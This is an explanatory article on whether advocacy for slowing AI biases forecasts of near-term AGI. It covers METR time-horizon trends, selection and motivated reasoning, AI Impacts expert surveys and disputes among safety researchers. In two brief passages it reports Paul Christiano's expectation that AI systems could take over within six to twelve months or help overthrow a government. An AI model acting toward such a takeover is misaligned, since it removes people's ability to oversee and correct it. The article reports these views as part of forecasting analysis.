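# Advocacy for slowing AI and bias in forecasts of near-term AGI

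## What the bias claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters publish very different dates for its arrival, from the next year or two to the middle of the century and beyond. Many of those who argue publicly for slowing AI development give early dates. Critics claim that these people publish dates that are too early because they want AI slowed down. According to the critics, a campaign needs an emergency, so the campaigners either come to believe that one is near or say that they do.

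The bias claim says that forecasts of AGI are too early and that advocacy for slowing AI is the reason, and these two parts need different evidence. The first can be checked by seeing when AGI arrives. The second is about causes, and forecasters can miss by a decade for reasons unrelated to policy. A biased forecast can also be correct. Someone who convinces himself that AGI will arrive in 2029 because that date helps a campaign has reasoned badly even if it does arrive that year.

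Many forecasts of near-term AGI come from one intellectual community. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes views common among AI safety researchers and in two overlapping movements, the rationalists, who are concerned with sound reasoning, and the effective altruists, who are concerned with doing the most good. People in these groups expect AI systems to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and they expect the resulting feedback loop to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Williams agrees that AI is heading in this direction but doubts that the change will be as fast or as large as they expect.

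### Timelines, medians and time horizons

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. People usually quote it as a single year, which could be the median or the modal year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 the pooled forecast of users on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, so the median was 2033. The modal year is the single most likely one. It is often earlier than the median, because a distribution over arrival dates stops at the present on one side and trails off for decades on the other. A forecaster can think 2029 is likelier than any other year and still give even odds that AGI comes after 2034. If a journalist reports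 2029 as her prediction, readers may think she expects AGI five years earlier than her median.

Forecasts also differ in the event they predict, so two forecasters who agree about how the future will unfold can still publish dates years apart. The Metaculus question requires general robotic abilities, which AGI in the sense used here does not, but it has no test for long independent projects or new scientific insight. In the survey of published AI researchers that 80,000 Hours reviews, the event was machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, follows two other milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and development and AI that can do all digital tasks.

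Much of the case for early dates rests on one measurement, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large suite of tasks that people have also completed, and scores each task's difficulty by how long the human testers took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), come from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying The Information's account, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Williams puts the doubling time at about seven months since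 2019 and three to four months since 2024.

A working year is about fifty working weeks, so getting from tasks of a week to tasks of a year takes between five and six doublings. At the faster speed of 3.6 months per doubling, that happens in the summer of 2028, and at the slower speed of seven months, it happens early in 2030. A forecaster could arrive at either date without a motive, but one with a motive could choose the speed that gives the date they prefer.

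ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through METR's calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

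The tasks also leave out some kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google released about real work inside the two companies. Models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam calls the forecasters honest and says they built their models before real-world data existed. If he is right, many forecasts of early AGI are wrong for a reason unrelated to advocacy, and campaigners made the same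 mistake as everyone else who extrapolated the same chart.

### Calls for a slowdown since 2023

Slowdown advocacy means public argument for pausing, capping or pacing the development of the most capable AI systems. It reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but no such pause followed.

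In October 2025 the same institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which goes further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. The signatories include neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In 2026 some leaders of AI companies asked for a slower pace, and in November Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

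Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement contains a forecast by its authors. The letter names no year for AGI, and the statement mentions "the coming decade" only as the AI companies' stated goal. A signature on either is evidence of a policy view, and a critic who wants to compare advocates' dates with the outcome has to collect the dates elsewhere.

### Four routes to an early date

If the forecast dates do turn out too early, at least four mechanisms could have produced the pattern, and only two involve any fault in the forecaster.

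**Motivated reasoning** is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Bias enters through the memories they search, the rules of inference they apply and the studies they pick apart. Forecasts of AGI leave a lot of room for this. A campaigner can extrapolate the doubling time since 2024 while a sceptic uses the one since 2019, and both can plausibly defend their choice.

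**Strategic exaggeration** is knowingly stating an earlier or later date than one believes, in order to influence others. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, 1999) models a related behaviour among forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they earn by being right. In a made-up example, growth of 3% has a 30% chance and ten forecasters predict it, while growth of 1% has a 5% chance and nobody predicts it. If those who are right share the publicity equally, each of the ten can expect 3% of it on average, while a lone forecaster who predicted 1% growth could expect 5%. So some forecasters depart from the consensus even though they have the same information as everyone else. In twenty years of published US growth forecasts, Laster and colleagues found support for the model's prediction that forecasters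 with the most to gain from publicity depart furthest from the consensus.

The result applies only partly to AGI. It explains outlying forecasts, but these can be late as well as early, since a forecast of 2090 would also get noticed. Economists are rewarded when their forecasts prove right within a year or so, whereas someone who predicts AGI in 2028 gets attention immediately, before the outcome is known. This makes exaggeration less risky in the short run, but it doesn't show how many people exaggerate.

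A **selection** effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins them, not from a change in anyone's reasoning. 80,000 Hours finds it in nearly every group of forecasters it reviews. The leaders of AI companies were optimistic about AI to begin with, and Metaculus users who answer questions about AGI seem unusually interested in the subject. The same effect applies to campaigners for a slowdown, because people who expect AGI in 2070 mostly campaign about other things.

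**Amplification** happens after forecasts are made, when some get more public attention than others, regardless of what the typical forecaster believes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with quotations from three of the most alarmed people in the field. One is Christiano, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. The article then notes that this view is an outlier, and that even in the AI safety community most people put such extreme risks a few years away. People who see only the quotations, on social media for instance, may mistake an outlying view for a typical one.

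None of the four is unique to people who want AI slowed down. A company leader who needs investors has a reason to forecast AGI early, and an opponent of regulation has a reason to forecast it late. People who already expect AGI late are also more likely to oppose regulation. The same standard of evidence applies to claims of bias in these groups as to claims of bias in the campaigners.

### Why a correlation between advocacy and early dates proves little

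Critics usually start from the correlation between calling for a pause and having short timelines. But short timelines plausibly lead people to want a pause. Someone who believes that AGI will arrive in three years and that nobody knows how to control it would naturally want a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause because he expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz reasons similarly. He has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027, so he concludes, "We need more time." The correlation alone therefore can't show whether advocacy biases forecasts or forecasts lead people to become advocates.

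An advocate's motives are also less simple than the critics assume. One of the studies in Kunda's review gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while men, who had no stake, showed no such difference. By that logic, someone who dreads AGI should look for reasons to think it is far off. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, introducing his return to a 2027 date with the word "Unfortunately" and saying he was "scared, sad, and angry". Those words fit sincere dread, though someone arguing for urgency might choose the same ones. But campaigners also have motives to think AGI is near. They want to have been right, want donors and colleagues to feel the urgency, and may have given up careers for the cause. The psychology establishes that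 motives can bias a forecast, but not which way an advocate's motives bias it on balance.

How far can selection go on its own? Take an invented population of honest forecasters whose medians follow a normal distribution around 2040 with a standard deviation of 8 years. Everyone whose median falls before 2035 becomes a campaigner, and nobody changes a forecast after joining. The cut-off lies 5/8, or 0.625, of a standard deviation below the mean, and about 27% of the forecasters fall below it. The mean of the part of a normal distribution below a cut-off is

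μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z)

where μ is the mean of everyone, σ the standard deviation, z the cut-off in standard deviations from the mean (here −0.625), φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve at that point and Φ(z) the area to its left. With the numbers put in, this is 2040 − 8 × 0.328 / 0.266, or about 2030. The forecasters who did not become campaigners average between 2043 and 2044. More than thirteen years separate the two groups, and nobody reasoned badly or told a lie.

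The campaigners can still be wrong. If AGI arrives in 2040, their average is ten years too early, and a government that took its dates from campaigners alone would have planned for the wrong decade. If it arrives in 2030, they are right on average and the others are more than thirteen years late. (The normal curve is a crude choice, since it gives one forecaster in twenty a median before 2027. Leaving those people out moves the campaigners' mean only to about 2032.)

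Suppose the critics are partly right, and motivated reasoning moves each campaigner's date two years earlier after they join. The group's mean becomes 2028. But a group with no motivated reasoning would have the same mean if people joined only when their median forecasts fell before about 2032. Someone who sees only the average of the campaigners' dates cannot tell these two cases apart, however many dates it includes.

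### Observations that would tell the routes apart

The test can start with the signed error, which is the forecast date minus the actual date. It is negative when the forecast was too early and positive when it was too late. AGI has no agreed arrival date, so the test has to use earlier milestones. In 2022, the AI researchers in the survey that 80,000 Hours reviews expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. It could do so by 2023 or 2024, so their error was plus three or four years. If critics of the campaigners are right, the campaigners' errors should be negative, and more so than those of forecasters with similar knowledge who don't campaign. That would show that the campaigners' dates tend to be too early but not why, since the honest campaigners in the invented example also have large negative errors. To separate motivated reasoning from selection, the test would have to compare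 each campaigner's forecasts before and after joining the campaign, alongside those of people who started with the same dates and did not join.

Two cautions apply to the scoring. First, many timelines are conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated condition is met, most often that no policy slows development. Mowshowitz, for example, says his dates become later if companies or governments limit the pace. If a campaigner forecasts AGI in 2032 on that condition, the campaign succeeds, and AGI comes in 2045, her forecast was not wrong by thirteen years. Second, forecasters who read the same charts make correlated errors, so a hundred campaigners who all extrapolated METR's trend provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

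Revisions to a forecast can provide evidence of bias before the outcome is known. An honest forecaster should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If she expects next year's evidence to pull her date earlier, she should move it now. A forecaster engaged in motivated reasoning would update quickly on alarming news and not at all on reassuring news. Both kinds of news appeared in November 2026. A METR report on 5 November found that, on well-specified tests, AI development at Anthropic was running roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI models, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar metric later that month, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Anyone who shortened a timeline after the METR report should also have updated at least slightly on OpenAI's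 finding.

Mowshowitz complained that people should have made many of that month's revisions earlier, on evidence that was already public. If so, their previous dates had been too late, the opposite of the error they are accused of. He also warned that some were overreacting, and he put the probability of full automation of AI research in 2027 at under 50%, lower than the estimate from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. An advocate who exaggerated for effect would have little reason to dispute his allies' early dates.

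A forecaster who keeps pushing back the predicted date of AGI may not be biased, although the pattern looks suspicious. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year, provided it has not arrived yet, has a median forecast between six and seven years away. If a year passes without AGI or other news, the median is still between six and seven years away. That forecaster can consistently say "about seven years" for as long as AGI fails to arrive. The fair criticism would be that the forecaster should have lowered the 10% after such a long wait.

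Comparing forecasters' private and public dates for AGI tests for strategic exaggeration and little else. A person who exaggerates believes one year and announces another, so the gap should appear wherever people have nothing to lose by being honest, or something to gain: in anonymous surveys, in leaked or disclosed letters, in bets, in decisions about pensions and mortgages, or under a scoring rule that rewards people most for stating their real probabilities. If private and public dates agree, the charge of exaggeration fails. This comparison can't detect motivated reasoning, because people who engage in it believe what they say. Testing for amplification requires comparing the forecasts that newspapers quote with the median forecast of everyone in the group, quoted or not.

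The bias claim can also be tested on people who expect AGI soon but don't advocate a slowdown, and on people who advocate a slowdown without expecting AGI soon. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years while their companies raced to build it. Their early dates did not come from wanting a slowdown, but they had an incentive to impress investors. Researchers who forecast early dates but have no campaign and nothing to sell would be better evidence that such dates can arise without advocacy. The most useful cases for the critics are people who joined the cause for reasons other than expecting AGI soon. The 2025 statement was signed by people worried about jobs, civil liberties and national security, many of whom had never published a date for AGI. If they start to forecast early dates after a few years among campaigners,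 while similar people outside the campaign do not, the difference can't be explained by early dates leading people to join, because these signatories had no date when they joined.

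## Collected predictions and surveys from AI Impacts

People suspected that wishes distort forecasts of AI long before anyone campaigned for a pause. The wish they had in mind was to live long enough to benefit. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, according to which people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. He got the idea partly from Pattie Maes of MIT, who had looked for people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. Each of them, she found, expected this at about the time they would turn seventy. Nobody kept her data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, led by Katja Grace.)

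*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered these from the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year to which the predictor assigned a 50% chance.

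For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of these, or 22%, placed human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is not much more than the figure of about 17% expected by chance if the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over thirty years in each direction.

AI Impacts later checked the law another way, by measuring the correlation between age and predicted waiting time in an edited version of the dataset. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would say fifty years, a sixty-year-old would say twenty, and the correlation would be −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

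This is evidence against wishful thinking as a strong influence on predicted AI dates, but it covers only the wish to escape death. Forecasters may have had little temptation to shift their dates for that reason, because human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, unlike the mind copying that interested Maes. The test also can't show whether people who dread AI or campaign about it shift their dates. AI Impacts suggested checking more broadly whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

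Armstrong and Sotala also tested a more cynical explanation, that researchers say AI is 15 to 25 years away because this gets them credit for working on something relevant and nobody can prove the date wrong during their careers. They found some support for it, since 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert put AI 16 to 25 years away. But honest people could produce the same cluster if they like round numbers or feel that a hard problem needs about one more generation of work.

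They also found the pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed. By 2012, only predictions that were too early could have failed, so those failures don't show that AI forecasts in general tend to be too early. A 1980 prediction that AI would arrive in 2060 might be wrong by just as much, but nobody would know yet.

The paper also concluded, because of a classification mistake, that experts' predictions look like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that marked predictions based on "expert authority", which mostly meant expert intuition without further reasons. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups, as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they gave some. Both authors accepted the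 correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation and found that the groups differed. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead. Among people outside AI and futurism, the figures were 13% and 50%.

### Who makes the predictions and which ones get published

The medians show the same split. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* covers statements made since 2000 and uses the first year for which each person seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not.

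| Group | Median year | Statements since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 6 |
| Others | 2101 | 6 |
| All | 2042 | 41 |

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes such gaps largely to selection. People who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in it. Selection could also make honest campaigners' forecasts differ from everyone else's.

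Differences between groups make the average predicted date too early only if the groups that predict earlier dates are overrepresented. AGI researchers are a small part of the AI field, but they made almost a third of the statements in the table. Of the surveys AI Impacts had on record, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts therefore expected collected predictions to be too early, by an amount on the order of decades.

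That estimate assumes that most of the gap between groups is bias, but AI Impacts admits that expertise is hard to rule out. AGI researchers may have known more about their subject. Their median of 2033 is the same as the Metaculus median from February 2026, which drew on many more years of evidence. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the researchers whom AI Impacts suspected of the most bias will have been better informed than their colleagues, though with only 13 statements, they could also have been lucky.

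Early dates also get into print more easily. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons:

1. People tend to publish beliefs that they think others don't hold. This favours very early dates, but also very late ones.
2. Someone who expects AGI in ten years worries about it more than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so talks about it more. Publishers probably prefer the more worrying book as well.
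3. People who compile predictions record "AI by 2029" and overlook "no AI by 2029". Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor made a bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the dataset counted only Kurzweil as having made a prediction.
4. Some omissions are impossible to repair. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade, those who expect it after 2050 will not mention it.
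5. Optimists are more likely to become experts, and experts are better placed to make credible predictions.

Surveys should be less affected by most of these biases than public statements are. Answering takes little time and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide whether to take part before they see the questions. AI Impacts found that the median predicted date in surveys was less than a decade later than in public statements. It calls this a very rough estimate.

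Neither analysis isolates motivated reasoning. The gaps between occupations combine selection, knowledge and whatever wishful thinking the members of a group share. The comparison of statements with surveys misses it, because people who believe their early dates give them in both. The comparison says more about strategic exaggeration. If authors routinely took twenty years off the dates they believed, anonymous surveys should come out about twenty years later than books, and the gap is under ten. (The people who answer surveys are mostly not those who write the books, so this is only a rough limit.)

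### An advocate in charge of a survey

Surveys reduce the problem of publicity, but the people who run them may have views of their own. Grace led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 edition was the 16th most discussed scientific paper of 2017. In the December essay *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people worried about extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without discussion. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try, but thought that the first guess "should be a strong 'probably'". She pointed out that societies already hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning, for safety or ethical reasons. Her options for slowing AI ranged from researchers declining to advance it to regulation that reduces the supply of computing power.

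This is much milder than the open letter that followed three months later, but it still means that an advocate runs a widely reported source of AGI dates. Her opening argument depends on how dangerous AI might be and would apply whether AGI is five or fifty years away, so she needed early dates less than many campaigners did. The survey's dates also come from other people, so her views could affect them only by influencing who answered, what the questions said or how AI Impacts processed the answers.

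For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. In a pilot, people who were offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than those who weren't, so the team offered the money to everyone. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with particular opinions. 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

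With a response rate of 15%, the survey's results could be substantially biased if the other 85% think differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (Grace, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that worried researchers dominated the sample. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, as AI safety researchers presumably would. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

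The strongest of these checks is the result for people who had thought little about the subject, but Grace reports it for the risk and not for the date. The most useful evidence on dates comes from researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia. They were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level AI eleven years earlier than other respondents did, so their lower participation made the overall date slightly later. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates.

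A few people seem to skip the survey for political reasons. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who ignored the invitation a quick way to explain why, and twelve did. Two said they wanted, among other reasons, to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. If such people also expect AGI later than average, the survey's date is earlier than researchers as a whole would give, but twelve replies are far too few to tell by how much. As a better test, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the reluctant ones answer differently.

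### The complaint that the survey leaned towards alarm

The 2023 results made headlines in January 2024, mostly for the 5% chance of human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objections of several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The article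 also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism and had previously backed campaigns about existential risk from AI.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She added that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. In the FAQ, she responds to the point about funders by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that she spent much of what she raised on paying respondents to reduce bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please funders.

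The critics have a point about framing, since a question that mentions extinction may make people think extinction is more likely. But their complaints are about estimates of risk, and cast less doubt on the predicted dates. When AI Impacts asked how soon human-level AI would arrive, respondents did not have to assume that it ever would. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. Dietterich's refusal is a small example of participation bias, which would affect the dates if people who share his view of the questions also expect human-level AI unusually late.

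### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and are stricter than AGI, which covers only cognitive work and does not require outperforming people at everything.

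In the 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. These dates should be close, because HLMI is defined by tasks and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The difference in instructions may have contributed, since they told only the respondents asked about HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about labour first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious, or some may have pictured actual adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

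The dates also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50%, while the other half estimated the probability within a given number of years, such as 20. For HLMI, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two methods equal weight.

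To combine the answers, Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. An advocate who wanted an early date would therefore have had many opportunities to favour one. She could also have published 2040 alone and dropped the question about occupations, whose answer weakens the case that AGI is near. Grace and her colleagues instead put both 2047 and 2116 in the abstract.

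*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods in the field, lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection of researchers who are optimistic about AI. If a change in wording can move the answer by 69 years, a difference of five or ten years between advocates and other people is weak evidence of bias unless both groups answered the same question.

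### Why the date moved thirteen years in one

The 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved by only one year, from 2061. The 50% date for full automation of labour also moved between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts added four publication venues in 2023, but respondents from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's, so the new venues don't explain the change.

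ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, as did Grace's essay and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI. Seeing what the new models could do seems a better explanation for the researchers' earlier dates than alarm at the campaign, which a critic might suspect. Alarm should also have made respondents more pessimistic, but the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and their answers to two more specific questions about extinction barely changed. However, their forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than their overall dates. On average they expected the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys only one year earlier than before.

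The respondents did not lean towards a slowdown either. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. The thirteen-year shift towards earlier dates therefore came from a group that was divided over a slowdown. A more direct test of the bias claim would compare the dates given by those who wanted slower progress and those who wanted faster progress. Even then, a difference could arise because people who expect AGI soon want more time, rather than because of bias.

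### Checking the surveys against events

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives the 50% date for HLMI as 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. It gives 2098 for the automation of all occupations, so the gap between the two wordings had shrunk to 56 years. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 replies, a rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

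AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner than we thought" is fair under either wording, since both dates had moved earlier. The answers were more than a year and a half old when they were published, which does not fit a survey designed to support a campaign. An advocate would presumably want to use a new, earlier date while it was fresh.

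AI may already have reached one of the survey's milestones. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054. One example of such a problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow.

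As of late October 2026, mathematicians had not formally validated the result, and Todd writes that validation could take several years. He also credits AI with hundreds of other solutions to open problems by October. OpenAI supplied computer-checked proofs for many of these solutions and warned that the others could contain errors. People could disagree about how many of the problems are famous enough to satisfy the survey question.

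If the Navier-Stokes proof holds, the 2054 forecast was 28 years too late. Even if the proof fails and AI doesn't solve such a problem until 2030, the forecast was 24 years too late. The previous survey, in 2023, was only slightly closer. Its respondents expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2050 and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in about 2045. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of a 2025 expert panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

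The mathematics forecast is also inconsistent with the HLMI forecast. A machine that does every task better than people must be able to solve famous mathematical problems, yet the survey puts HLMI in 2042 and the mathematics in 2054. AI Impacts asks each respondent about only a few tasks, so most never had to reconcile the two dates. But 2042 is hard to treat as a considered estimate when the same survey puts a necessary step twelve years later.

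Other evidence points in the same direction. The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code three or four years later than it did. Each new survey has also produced an earlier date for HLMI, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024. If the earlier respondents had weighed the evidence well, some of the revisions should have moved the date later, although there have been only three revisions and the respondents changed each time.

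Anyone who checks recent surveys for errors now will find mostly forecasts that were too late, the reverse of the problem with the failed predictions of 2012. A forecast for 2054 can turn out too late at any time, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed. The mathematics question also drew attention because the miss was so large. A fairer score would cover all of the dozens of tasks in the surveys and count those that AI failed to do by the predicted date. Even so, a miss of 24 years or more is too large for the timing of the scoring alone to explain.

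None of this shows that 2042 is too late a forecast for HLMI. Respondents can underestimate progress in mathematics and overestimate progress in electrical wiring, which HLMI also requires. But the errors found so far fit poorly with two theories. The first is AI Impacts' selection argument, which implies that AI researchers give dates that are too early, possibly by decades. On the milestones scored here, their dates were too late. Either selection has a smaller effect than AI Impacts thought, or some habit of underestimating progress has outweighed it. It may also matter that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because their employers publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. The second theory is that an advocate's survey would produce dates that are too early. If Grace's views made the answers earlier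 at all, the effect was too small to offset the respondents' own caution.

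## Accusations of bias among AI safety researchers

People who worry about AI risk have also accused one another of distorting forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in a post called "The AI Timelines Scam" that money and social pressure were producing dates that were too early. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wants AI development halted, accused Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, of favouring dates that were too late. Both inferred bias from what forecasters stood to gain, as critics of slowdown campaigners do, though neither was talking about those campaigners.

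### Taylor's case against short timelines

Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

She thought the people who gained from predicting early success were those raising money. Funders value a project more if they expect it to succeed soon, so its leaders have a reason to promise early results. Henry Markram, founder of the Human Brain Project, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union put 1.3 billion euros into the project, which did not produce the simulation.

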